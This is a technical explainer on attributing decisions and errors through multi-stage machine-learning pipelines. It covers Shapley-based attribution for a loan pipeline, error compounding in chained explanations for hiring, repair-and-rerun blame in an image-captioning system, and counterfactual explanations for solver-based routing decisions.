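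To check the attributions, the team ran ablation tests, which replace features with baseline values and measure how the output changes. Replacing the five features with the largest positive attributions should lower the output sharply, and replacing the five most negative should raise it. The team tested 1,000 applicants, with 100 baselines each. Chen and colleagues report that G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best of three general-purpose methods, all of which had access to the full pipeline. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the two strongest, KernelSHAP and IME. It did much better on the tests than the third, LIME, and was about ten times faster.

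The speed matters because an exact brute-force calculation would have to consider 2²², or about four million, combinations of features for every baseline. However, the ablation tests use the attributions only to decide which features to replace, so a method that doubled every attribution would get the same result. The tests therefore support using the method to find the main factors, but provide little evidence about whether to assign a late payment 30 or 60 per cent of the responsibility.

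The bank's own attributions showed that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important, which would tell an applicant little. Propagating the attributions further back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, with older accounts counting in the applicant's favour. The credit score relied on the number of months since the last missed payment, but a low number counted in the applicant's favour. This is surprising, since a recent missed payment should be a bad sign. It may reflect how the data set codes people who never missed one. Without that background, an applicant could easily misinterpret the explanation, even if it described the model accurately.

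The intermediate results can also help an engineer. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model built from decision trees to combine the outputs of five neural networks that predicted mortality. Attributions to these outputs showed that high predictions from one network lowered the combined prediction. Attributions to the original features alone would not have revealed this.

### A correct total can hide a wrong split

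The proof guarantees only that the contributions add up. In the pump example, this rule's 73 to 27 split and the end-to-end split of 50 to 50 both added up.

The split can be much further off when upstream effects nearly cancel. Suppose a late payment takes 40 points off an applicant's credit score and a long credit history adds 41, leaving her one point above the baseline. The bank's model adds 0.05 to the probability of repayment for any score above the baseline. G-DeepSHAP divides this 0.05 by the one-point difference and multiplies the result by each feature's points, so the late payment gets −2.00 and the long history +2.05. These add up to the correct total, but no feature can change a probability by 2. Running the whole pipeline on every combination of the two features gives the late payment 0 and the long history 0.05. Averaging over many baselines reduces the error in a case like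 this but doesn't remove it.

The opposite problem occurs when the two effects cancel exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that their rule gives exact Shapley values when every stage is linear, but their convention for division by zero creates an exception. If an applicant loses 40 points and gains 40, her score does not change, so the convention gives both features zero. In a linear model where each point is worth 0.0025, they should receive −0.10 and +0.10. The explanation would therefore not show the applicant that her late payment counted against her.

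Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased and accept the bias in return for speed. They also note that it may violate some of the usual requirements for attributions, such as giving identical attributions to two models that behave identically but are built differently. They suggest using the method for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they consider it more appropriate to run to completion a method that meets the requirements, or to use a directly interpretable model.

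Their strongest evidence for debugging comes from a simulated data error. They trained a model of mortality on health survey data, then recorded people's weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some of the later surveys. Attributions for the model's predictions barely revealed the mistake. The team then treated the measure of the model's error as one more stage and propagated attributions back from it. These attributions clearly linked the extra errors to weight among people who had died, but not among survivors. In this model, a higher weight lowered the predicted risk of death, so the mistake made correct predictions of survival more confident.

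Refusing someone a loan is a high-stakes decision, so this advice implies that a lender should prefer an exact method or a simpler model. Chen and colleagues reply that neither is feasible when the models belong to different companies, and they consider their method a promising direction for that case. Their evidence suggests that a lender could reasonably use it to identify the features behind a score. The lender should check the percentages before quoting them to an applicant, for example by asking the credit agency to recalculate the score without the late payment.

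### Multiplying slopes through a hiring pipeline

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion about explanations passed between companies. Its example is an employer's hiring tool. One company's software reads scanned documents, another's extracts the text, and a third model predicts the candidate's quality before the employer's tool makes a recommendation. The employer has to explain the recommendation but can examine only its own model.

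They study explanations that give slopes, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in each input. A local linear explanation of a model *g* at the point *z* is the set of slopes *W* that best predicts the model's outputs nearby:

$$E_\delta(g,z)\in\arg\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_u\,\bigl\|g(z+\delta u)-g(z)-W^{\top}(\delta u)\bigr\|^2.$$

Here *u* is a random change of length at most 1, and δ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The first two terms give the actual change in output, and the last gives the change that the slopes predict. (The paper omits δ from the last term, but without it *W* would not approach the model's true slopes as the neighbourhood shrinks.) In practice, a company estimates the slopes by trying many small changes, as LIME does. This can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation, and the result always contains some error.

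To join the explanations, each company multiplies its own slopes by those it receives from upstream. This is the chain rule of calculus. Number the stages from the employer's tool, stage 1, back to the furthest upstream, stage *d*. As before, *h*ᵢ is one stage alone and *f*ᵢ is the pipeline up to and including that stage. Hats mark estimates:

$$\hat E_\delta(f_i,x)=\hat E_\delta(h_i,z_i)^{\top}\,\hat E_\delta(f_{i+1},x).$$

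For example, if another year of experience raises the quality score by 4 points and each point raises the employer's prediction by 0.02, the year raises the prediction by 0.08. Errors multiply as well, so if both companies overestimate their slopes by 10 per cent, the combined slope is 21 per cent too high.

### How the error grows with the length of the chain

Hopkins and colleagues measure the error of an explanation by adding up the squared errors of all its slopes. If *e*₁ is the expected error of the composed explanation at the employer's stage and *e*_d the error at the furthest upstream stage, their theorem gives

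$$e_1\;\le\;C_3^{\,d-1}\,e_d\;+\;C_4\sum_{\tau=1}^{d-1}C_3^{\,\tau-1}.$$

The first term is the original error after it has passed down the chain, and the second contains the errors that the other stages add. The constants have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d* | The number of stages |
| σ² | The variance of the random error in each estimated slope |
| *n* | The number of values that each stage outputs |
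| *C*₁ | An upper limit on how strongly a stage can amplify a change in its inputs, squared |
| *C*₂ | An upper limit on the squared size of the true explanation at any upstream stage |
| *C*₃ = *C*₁ + *nσ*² | The factor by which existing error can grow at each stage |
| *C*₄ = *C*₂*nσ*² | The new error that each stage can add |

The theorem assumes that the models are smooth, that the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero, and that each stage's error averages zero and is independent of everything upstream. A company that consistently overstated the same factor would violate the assumption that errors average zero.

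Suppose there are five stages, the first error is 0.01 and *C*₄ is 0.1. If *C*₃ is 2, the limit is

$$2^4\times0.01+0.1\times(1+2+4+8)=0.16+1.50=1.66.$$

If *C*₃ is 0.5, the same calculation gives about 0.19. The next table shows how the limit changes with the number of stages.

| Stages | *C*₃ = 0.5 | *C*₃ = 1 | *C*₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 56.22 |

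The limit therefore grows exponentially only if *C*₃ is above 1. It grows by the same amount with every stage if *C*₃ is exactly 1, and levels off if *C*₃ is below 1.

A low *C*₃ does not guarantee an accurate explanation, because the stages then also shrink the true slopes. For example, the middle row's 0.19 could come from *C*₁ = 0.4, *C*₂ = 1 and *nσ*² = 0.1. A true explanation with an initial squared size of 1 would then shrink to at most 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, by the time it reaches the employer. An error well below the limit of 0.19 could still be larger than the explanation.

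Hopkins and colleagues also show that the error can reach the limit. In their example, every stage scales its inputs by the same amount and the true explanation stays the same size throughout the chain, which requires *C*₁ to be 1. *C*₃ is then 1 + *nσ*², which is above 1 whenever the estimates contain any error, so the error can grow exponentially. The growth can still be slow, and the limit stays small for short chains with accurate explanations. With *nσ*² = 0.01, *C*₂ = 1 and a first error of 0.01, for example, the limit after five stages is about 0.05.

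According to the paper, laws that require explanations must either keep the chain short and narrow or demand greater accuracy from upstream companies as the chain grows. An employer could avoid the problem by querying all the upstream models for an end-to-end explanation, but the paper assumes that most would not, since this could raise the cost of using those models by several orders of magnitude.

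### A longer route to a changed decision

Hopkins and colleagues tested chains that also branch. In their simulation, each model receives the applicant's 12 features and the outputs of several upstream models, which have upstream models of their own. They varied the depth of this tree and its width, the number of models feeding into each one. All the models were small neural networks trained on artificial data. In each of 50 trials, the team compared composed explanations with end-to-end ones at 100 points. Both kinds used LIME with 50 or 100 queries.

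As the tree became deeper or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions and the typical squared difference between them grew. For the best-matching tenth of cases, that difference seemed to shrink slightly, but it was already tiny.

They also measured how the difference would affect someone who acted on the explanation, such as an applicant who changes her features in the recommended direction until the prediction flips from rejection to acceptance. The distance to acceptance was consistently longer with the composed explanation, and the gap widened with depth and width.

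If the boundary between rejection and acceptance is flat, the shortest route crosses it at a right angle. An applicant who follows a wrong direction, at an angle θ to that route, has to go 1/cos θ times as far. That is 25 per cent further when cos θ is 0.8 and twice as far when it is 0.5. In practice, the extra distance could mean another year of training in a skill that hardly affects the result.

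The simulation is only loosely connected to hiring. Hopkins and colleagues did not aim for models that predict well, and note that untrained ones would have worked too. The distances also ignore that some features, such as a postcode, are easier to change than others, such as years of experience. The end-to-end explanations are estimates from 50 or 100 queries, so part of the measured difference comes from error in those estimates. That error alone does not obviously explain why the difference grows with depth and width.

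### Why one paper is hopeful and the other is not

Both methods multiply explanations along a chain, but they differ in how each company explains its own model. Chen and colleagues let every company use the inner workings of its model, which gives exact Shapley values for that stage if the model is linear or a decision tree. Hopkins and colleagues have every company estimate its slopes from a limited number of queries. If the slopes were exact, σ² and the first error would both be zero, and so would the limit in their theorem.

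G-DeepSHAP can divide a score's credit wrongly even if every stage explanation is perfect, and more computing time does not correct this. The theorem concerns a different kind of error, random errors in the stage explanations, which a company can reduce by making more queries. A long pipeline with estimated attributions could have both problems.

The tests also differ. The loan test uses a pipeline with only two layers of models and measures whether the method finds influential features. The hiring simulation has deeper trees and measures whether an applicant would be sent in the right direction, a harder standard. Nobody has shown that G-DeepSHAP meets that standard on the loan data. The more hopeful paper is the better guide for an applicant who wants to know the main reasons for a refusal, but the warning matters more to one who plans to spend a year improving her chances.

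### Slopes at a threshold

The theorem on hiring does not cover the loan pipeline, because the bank's model uses decision trees. These give the same output throughout each range of inputs, so the model's slope is zero almost everywhere. Multiplying the credit agency's slopes by zero would suggest that no feature mattered.

The same happens with any fixed cut-off. If a lender approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, the slope of the decision at 599 is zero, although one more point would get an applicant the loan. Fitting a line to scores spread evenly around 599, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, gives a nonzero slope if the range is wide enough to include the cut-off, but the size of the slope depends on the width of the range.

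| Neighbourhood | Slope per point | Points she would seem to need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points either way | 0 | No number is enough |
| 2 points either way | 0.28 | About 4 |
| 10 points either way | 0.07 | About 13 |

None of these gives the correct answer of one point. G-DeepSHAP can produce a total across a threshold because it compares two whole cases instead of measuring a slope, but it still divides that total in the proportions that apply to the score.

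Solvers cause the same problem. When pump A is not urgent, the water company's solver repairs B and C if A's repair is worth less than 5, and A and C if it is worth more. A small change in that value on either side of 5 doesn't change the plan, so the slope is zero. The manager waiting for pump B needs to know how far the value would have to fall before the plan changed, which can't be calculated from the slope.

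## Tracing errors through an image-captioning pipeline

Attributions and slopes describe how a pipeline's output depends on its inputs. An engineer who has to improve the pipeline also needs to know which stage to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested a way to find out on a system that wrote captions for photographs. The system had three learned stages:

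- **Visual detector:** It listed words that might describe the image, each with a confidence score. Its vocabulary was the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
- **Language model:** This statistical model, much simpler than today's language models, used the listed words to write the 500 likeliest captions. It had no access to the image.
- **Caption reranker:** It compared the captions with the image and chose the best match.

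The stages learned separately from the same collection of 160,000 images, each with five captions written by people.

### Repairing one stage and rerunning the rest

The method has four steps:

1. People rate the captions that the system currently produces.
2. People correct the output of one stage.
3. The later stages run again on the corrected output.
4. People rate the new captions.

This is like the water company's test, where it turned off pump A's urgent flag and solved the problem again, except that here people supply the new interface value. Replay applies the same idea to recorded runs of language-model agents.

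Nushi and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To repair the detector, workers looked at the image and added or removed objects and activities. Workers repairing the language model did not see the image, because the model had no access to it either. They marked implausible or badly written captions, which the team then deleted. For the reranker, workers saw the image with its ten highest-ranked captions in random order and picked up to three. The caption picked most often became the system's output.

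The team tried this on 1,000 images. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Repaired stage | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers expected the detector to matter most, but repairing the reranker helped more. The list of candidates often included a better caption than the one the system chose. For 46.1 per cent of images, no worker picked the system's choice.

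However, the reranker can only choose among the captions it receives. For 19.2 per cent of images, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so reranking alone could give a satisfactory caption for at most 80.8 per cent. The three repairs together exceeded that limit, probably because the earlier repairs added good captions to lists that had none.

The small gain from the language model is harder to interpret because workers could delete its bad captions but not write better ones. They removed the system's chosen caption for a quarter of the images, yet the share of satisfactory captions rose by only 1.5 points. Nushi and colleagues explain that most captions with language mistakes also had other problems. The gain therefore measures the value of filtering captions, and a better language model might have helped much more. Nushi and colleagues recommend improving the language model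 together with the detector, because the language model's weaknesses limited the benefit of a better word list.

The repairs and ratings cost at most $1,850 in total, about half of it for the language model. This is cheap compared with building three better models to see which one helps.

### Gains that add up on average

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything. On average, the stages' contributions to the error therefore appear to be additive.

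The gains from repairing each stage can add up across a set of images without adding up for any single image. Suppose one image gets a good caption if either the detector or the reranker is perfect, and another needs both to be perfect. Repairing either stage alone fixes only the first image, so the separate gains add up to two images. Repairing both stages also fixes two images.

To find such interactions, an engineer has to test combinations of repairs. Three stages have eight combinations, including the one with no repair. Nushi and colleagues report five and leave out the three pairs, so their figures are not enough to calculate a Shapley value for each stage.

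They do report separate results for two kinds of detector repair, and combining them did not increase the gain. Correcting only the objects gave 69.1 per cent satisfactory captions. Correcting only the activities gave 57.1 per cent, slightly below the unrepaired system, and correcting both gave 68.0 per cent, slightly below objects alone. These two drops amount to 7 and 11 images, so they could be chance differences in the ratings. They could also plausibly be real, because the language model could not always build a sensible sentence from the corrected activities and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

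### A caption with three faulty stages

The system captioned a photograph of a cake, with no blender in it, "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed "blender" with a confidence of only 0.57. The language model used the word in an odd sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the word's low score. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) add in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that the sentence ranked only 108th among the language model's 500.

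Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three stages' effects on this caption. If repairing any one stage would have prevented the error, each stage's fault is a but-for cause, and Shapley values would give each stage one third of the blame. This describes the case fairly, but it doesn't help an engineer who can repair only one stage decide which to repair. The averages over 1,000 images are more useful for that decision.

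### A correct repair that made the caption worse

Another photograph showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The repair removed "computer" and raised the confidence of the correct words to 1. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear, although there was no person in the picture.

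According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model added a person to wear the glasses because a teddy bear wearing glasses was an unlikely phrase. Kästner and colleagues say the cause is hard to establish, but they suspect the new emphasis on "glasses", whose confidence had been only 0.63. Rerunning the pipeline with "computer" removed and the other scores unchanged would test their explanation.

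### Why blame is easier in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with a program that prepares tax returns. One component calculates income, another calculates deductions and a third writes the return. Each has a specification that determines the correct output for every input. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the income component is at fault, since the deductions component produced the correct output for the income it received. Correcting a component should never turn a correct return into a wrong one, although it may expose a second bug that the first had hidden.

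Learned stages have no such specification. Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down rules for a good one. They also expect some wrong outputs, so a single mistake does not prove that a stage is defective. The detector's 0.57 for "blender" could be an error, or it could reflect justified uncertainty that the reranker should have taken into account. Unless people agree on what each stage is responsible for, they can reasonably disagree about which one to blame.

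Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. In one of Kästner and colleagues' examples, a blog uses one plug-in that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plug-in runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Each plug-in does what its developer intended, but neither developer planned for the other plug-in.

### Stages that compensate for earlier errors

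A learned stage may adapt to common mistakes in its inputs. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker could have learned to give lower scores to captions that mention people if the language model often added people who were not in the image. This correction helps only while the earlier stage keeps making the same mistakes.

The same can happen when the later stage consists of rules written by people. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) describe a finance department that scans receipts with a text reader, then checks the company names against a list of known fakes, such as "Nlke". They simulated an update that trained the text reader on more data, some of it with similar characters mislabelled. Its average accuracy on single characters rose from 64 to 77 per cent, but it became much worse at recognising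 some characters, including the digit 0 and the lower-case letter l.

A fake name escapes the list if the reader gets even one character wrong. If *a*(*c*) is the reader's accuracy on character *c*, and errors on different characters are independent, the chance of misreading a word is

$$P(\text{misread})=1-\prod_{c}a(c).$$

By this estimate, the chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55 to 86.4 per cent. Small error rates build up over the characters of a word, much as they do over the stages of a pipeline.

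Retraining the later stage does not always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that estimates depth from pairs of photographs and uses the result to detect cars. A new depth model reduced the average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21. The team retrained the car detector to work with the new model, but the detector's average precision, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new depth model was better at short range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

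With perfect depth information, the same detector scored 68.06. Simulating a perfect repair would have correctly shown that depth was a major bottleneck, yet a real improvement in the depth model made car detection worse. The gains in the captioning study should be read with the same caution, because workers simulated nearly perfect stages. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing more realistic repairs by using only some of the workers' corrections.

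Repairs that make the whole pipeline worse may be uncommon. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, report that a pipeline of language models often improves when any one of its modules improves. They used this pattern to choose a model for each module, which raised accuracy by 5 to 70 per cent over using one model throughout. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind their analysis do not always hold. An engineer can reasonably guess that improving one stage will improve the pipeline, but still has to rerun the whole pipeline to check.

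### Repairs that later stages hide

Later stages can also suppress errors. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. With the threshold for a planning error set at 0.1 metres, only about 3 per cent of the errors could cause a system failure such as a collision, compared with 31 per cent at 0.5 metres.

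Wang and colleagues blame a module for a failure only if it made an error and all the others worked correctly throughout. By this standard, they could not blame any single module for 47 of the 98 failures that one existing test method found, or for 190 of the 265 that another found.

Suppression makes an unsuccessful repair hard to interpret. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) examines an investment pipeline in a simulated market. One stage estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, another generates scenarios of future returns, and a solver chooses the portfolio. Replacing the estimated market state with the true one had no detectable effect on the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk), which changed by 0.041 with a margin of error of 0.153.

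The estimates were poor, but the scenario generator may have hidden any benefit of correcting them. Even when given the true state, the generator reproduced only 29 per cent of the difference in average returns between rising and crisis markets. Bypassing it raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.68. Alzahrani therefore treats a successful repair as evidence of a bottleneck, but records an unsuccessful one as "unresolved" if a later stage could have masked its effect. By the same reasoning, the failed activity repairs in the captioning study do not show that the detector already recognised activities well enough.

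### Assigning blame from statistics

Repair-and-rerun requires outputs that people can read and correct. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes an automatic method that needs neither human repairs nor correct answers. The method alters an image, for example with fog or blur, and compares each stage's outputs for the original and altered versions.

Each stage has to pass a set of checks, called metamorphic relations, which specify what should stay the same. One of their test systems inspects railway scenes. Its object detector must meet four conditions on the altered image:

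- It reports no objects that it did not report in the original.
- The box around each remaining object closely matches the original box. The area the two boxes share must be more than 90 per cent of the total area they cover.
- The objects' labels stay the same.
- It calls no classifier that it did not call before.

The classifiers, which read details such as the limit on a speed sign, have to give the same label as before.

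A run counts as a system failure if any stage breaks any check. Let *Z*ᵢ be 1 if stage *i* breaks a check in a given run and 0 if it passes them all. Over *F* failures, the stage's fault score and its normalised share of the blame are

$$FC_i=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{\text{failures}}Z_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}.$$

Suppose that in 100 failures, the detector alone breaks a check in 60, a classifier alone in 20, and both in 20. Their fault scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets 67 per cent of the blame and the classifier 33 per cent. Now suppose that in the 20 shared failures, the classifier went wrong only because the detector sent it a badly cropped sign. Repairing the detector would fix 80 failures and repairing the classifier would fix 20. The fault scores would stay the same, because they record which stages failed together, not whether one failure caused the other.

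The procedure also adds a point to a stage's count if the stage ran on only one of the two images. It can therefore assign some of the blame to a classifier because the detector failed to call it.

The checks also miss some errors. A detector that misses every object in fog meets all four conditions because it reports nothing new. A stage that makes the same mistake on both images also passes, so a detector that listed a nonexistent blender each time would look reliable. Conversely, a run counts as a failure even if a later stage corrects the error and the final output stays the same.

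### What the tests of SETA establish

Chowdhury and D'Souza report scores for the railway system under ten kinds of image alteration. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the tests. The detector had the highest score under all ten. For changes in brightness, for example, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.20 for the main-signal classifier.

These numbers do not fit the paper's definitions. Normalised shares should add up to 1, but the published scores add up to 1.05 for brightness and 0.25 for one kind of noise. They cannot all be unnormalised fault scores either. Those must add up to at least 1, because at least one stage breaks a check in every failure. The published scores may be error rates over all runs, which would still suggest that the detector is the least stable stage but would not measure its share of the blame.

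A second test used three image classifiers that vote on a label. SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points and ranked a custom-built network as the least accurate. VGG16 was actually the least accurate, but only slightly, at 79.84 per cent against 80.00 for the custom-built network. The classifiers do not feed into one another, so this test could not show whether SETA traces errors along a chain. The third test treated a text reader as a single stage. None of the tests planted a fault in a known stage to see whether SETA would find it.

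Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. They suggest adding interventions in future work, which repair-and-rerun already provides. The two methods could work well together. SETA can check thousands of runs with few resources and flag suspicious stages, and an engineer can then repair those stages' outputs to see whether the final result improves.

### True explanations of wrong inputs

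An explanation of one stage can be faithful even when that stage received a wrong input. For the blender caption, a faithful explanation of the language model would be that it built the sentence from the listed words "blender", "on" and "cake". A reader who cannot see the photograph, such as a blind user of the captioning system, might take this as evidence that there was a blender. Adding the detector's confidence of 0.57 would let the reader know that "blender" was doubtful.

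This would not solve the problem that arises when one component learns to compensate for another's errors. If the reranker had learned to give lower scores to captions that mention people, because the language model had mentioned people who were not in the photographs, a faithful attribution would show that the word "person" lowered a caption's score, even for a photograph of a person. It would not show why, because the language model's past mistakes do not appear in any stage's explanation of that photograph. If the developers later installed a language model that did not make this mistake, the attribution would still be faithful, but the reranker would be correcting for an error that no longer occurred.

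## Explaining solver and planner decisions in terms of the predictor's inputs

A dispatcher who disagrees with a solver's decision usually has an alternative in mind and wants to know what would have made it the right choice. Many solvers use numbers predicted by a learned model, so the answer often lies in that model. Researchers call such pipelines predict-then-optimize systems. For example, a battery operator forecasts electricity prices before scheduling when to charge, and a delivery company forecasts travel times before choosing routes.

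Suppose a delivery company's predictor uses the forecast rain *r*, from 0 (dry) to 1 (very heavy), to estimate travel times on three roads.

| Road | Minutes | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 20 + 15*r* | 32.0 | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| Motorway | 28 + 2*r* | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Town road | 24 + 8*r* | 30.4 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

Today's forecast is 0.8, so the solver chooses the motorway. A driver who has always taken the river road asks why.

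An explanation of the solver's choice in terms of the weather has to account for both the predictor and the solver. The explanation for the solver stage alone is that the river road takes 2.4 minutes longer. From this, the driver might wrongly conclude that the solver would have chosen the river road in weather that made it 2.4 minutes faster. Rain of 0.64 would make it that much faster, but it would also speed up the other two roads. The motorway would take 29.3 minutes, the town road 29.1 and the river road 29.6, so the river road would still be the slowest.

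### Better than the chosen decision, or best of all

Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, start from the alternative decision and work back to the nearest inputs that would have justified it. They define two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A relative explanation gives inputs for which the alternative would have cost no more than the chosen decision. An absolute explanation gives inputs for which the alternative would have been the best decision available. If *G*(*x*, *z*) is the expected cost of decision *z* given inputs *x*, *z*\* is the chosen decision and *z*ᵃˡᵗ is the alternative, the two conditions are

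$$\text{relative: } G(x,z^{alt})\le G(x,z^*),\qquad \text{absolute: } z^{alt}\in\arg\min_{z} G(x,z).$$

The river road is faster than the motorway when 20 + 15*r* is less than 28 + 2*r*, which means rain below 8/13, or about 0.615. To be the fastest of the three, it also has to be faster than the town road, which requires rain below 4/7, or about 0.571. At 0.6, the river road is faster than the motorway, but the solver would choose the town road.

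The wording of the answer therefore matters, because it is true to say "Below 0.615, the river road would have been faster than the motorway" but false to say "Below 0.615, we would have sent you by the river road". The relative explanation suits a company comparing its old practice with the system's recommendation. A driver who wants to know when the dispatch would change needs the absolute one.

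Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, so the nearest absolute explanation is never closer to the actual inputs than the nearest relative one. Neither is guaranteed to exist. For example, a road that takes 35 minutes in all weather would never be the right choice, so a driver who prefers it should be told that no forecast would have led the solver to choose it.

### Searching through past cases

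The pipelines that Forel and colleagues explain do not use formulas like the ones above. Their predictor gives each past case a weight that reflects how similar it is to the present one, and the solver picks the decision with the lowest weighted cost:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\sum_i w_i(x)\,c(z,y^i).$$

Here *c*(*z*, *y*ⁱ) is what decision *z* would have cost in past case *i*. A nearest-neighbour predictor gives equal weight to the *k* most similar past cases and no weight to the rest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups called leaves. Each tree divides its weight equally among the past cases in the same leaf as the present one, and the forest averages the trees' weights.

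To find a relative explanation, the method calculates how much more the alternative would have cost than the chosen decision in each past case. It then looks for the inputs closest to the real ones that make the weighted average of these differences zero or less.

Suppose the delivery company has records of only four days, and its predictor uses the two most similar.

| Rain on the day | River road minus motorway, in minutes |
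|---|---|
| 0.9 | +3.7 |
| 0.7 | +1.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | −5.4 |

For today's forecast of 0.8, the two nearest days have rain of 0.9 and 0.7, and the river road is 2.4 minutes slower on average. Just below 0.7, the nearest days become those with 0.7 and 0.5, and the river road is 0.2 minutes faster. The relative explanation is therefore rain just under 0.7, although the travel times themselves cross at 0.615. By the same calculation, the river road becomes the best of the three roads only below 0.45, whereas the threshold from the travel times themselves is 0.571. Both answers are faithful to this pipeline, which has only four days of data, but they would mislead a driver who took them as facts about the roads.

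The decision changes only when a past case enters or leaves the set of nearest neighbours or, for a forest, when the inputs move to a different leaf of a tree. Forel and colleagues therefore use integer programming, a form of optimization that can handle yes-or-no variables. These variables record which past cases are among the *k* nearest, or which leaf of each tree the inputs fall into. If the search runs to completion, no explanation is closer than the one it finds.

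Absolute explanations are harder because the alternative has to beat every other decision, and even a modest road network has a vast number of possible routes. The general method adds rivals one at a time. With the travel-time formulas, it would go as follows:

1. Find the nearest rain level at which the river road matches the motorway, 0.615.
2. Run the solver at that level. It chooses the town road.
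3. Rule out that level, require the river road to match the town road as well, and search again. The answer is now 0.571.
4. Run the solver again. No road is faster than the river road, so the search ends.

When the decision problem is linear, a few extra constraints can certify that the alternative is optimal, and a single search is enough.

Forel and colleagues timed the method on four standard problems, using forests of 100 trees or 10 nearest neighbours. The table gives average times in seconds over 100 tests, with 200 past cases.

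| Decision problem | Relative, forest | Relative, neighbours | Absolute, forest | Absolute, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 23.9 |
| Production and shipping | 0.5 | 4.1 | 14.4 | 53.3 |
| Shortest path | 1.4 | 24.3 | 5.5 | 141.5 |
| Shortest path, judged by its worst outcomes | 45.2 | 37.7 | 48.6 | 203.5 |

The method scales well for forests, finding explanations in reasonable time with up to 500 features and 5,000 past cases. The time it needs for nearest neighbours grows quickly with the number of past cases.

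The team also checked whether the explanations identified the right features. In the stock-ordering problem, they took the alternative decision from a second, known set of inputs and measured whether the explanation moved towards those inputs. Absolute explanations did so almost perfectly, and relative ones mostly did. When the team added irrelevant features, relative explanations tended not to change them, while absolute explanations stayed closely aligned with the second set of inputs on relevant and irrelevant features alike.

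In Forel and colleagues' most realistic example, the pipeline used travel times from Uber to choose a northern route across downtown Los Angeles over a southern one at midday. Changing only the time of day, from midday to early morning, made the southern route optimal. The searches for a relative and an absolute explanation both found this change, in 43 and 63 seconds respectively. Forel and colleagues interpret this result to mean that traffic on the southern route is heavier at midday than in the early morning. This is plausible, but the explanation only shows that the ranking of the two routes reverses. The ranking could also reverse because the northern route is slower in the morning.

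### Changes too small to see

The integer programs above do not cover pipelines that predict costs with a deep neural network, as many newer ones do. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) explains these pipelines using gradient-based search. Its main example uses terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft. A network estimates the cost of crossing each area from the map, and a solver finds the lowest-cost path from the upper left corner to the lower right. An explanation describes how the map would have to differ for another path to have the lowest cost.

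The obvious approach is to find the smallest pixel change that makes the solver switch paths, but the resulting map looks the same as the original. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues had to magnify the difference tenfold to show it.

The nearest counterfactual spreads invisible changes across the whole map, instead of turning a patch of forest into grass, because the map has so many inputs. A map of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values. If a tiny change to each one shifts the cost comparison by 0.0001, all of them together shift it by almost 2.8. Security researchers call a map changed in this way an adversarial example, because an attacker can use one to make a model fail.

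This counterfactual is faithful, since the pipeline really would choose the other path. An engineer could also use it to see that the system is fragile, but it does not help someone who wants to know which terrain made the difference.

CF-OPT keeps its explanations realistic with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same maps. The encoder compresses a map into 64 numbers and the decoder turns 64 numbers back into a map. CF-OPT searches over the 64 numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is a map the decoder can draw. If *x*₀ is the original map, *d*(*u*) is the map drawn from the numbers *u*, and β is a chosen weight, the search solves

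$$\min_u\;\|x_0-d(u)\|^2+\beta\,(\|u\|-R)^2\quad\text{such that the alternative path is optimal on } d(u).$$

The first term keeps the new map close to the original. The second term keeps *u* in the region where real maps lie. Training makes the encoded maps roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and a vector of 64 numbers drawn from that distribution nearly always has a length close to the square root of 64, so *R* is about 8.

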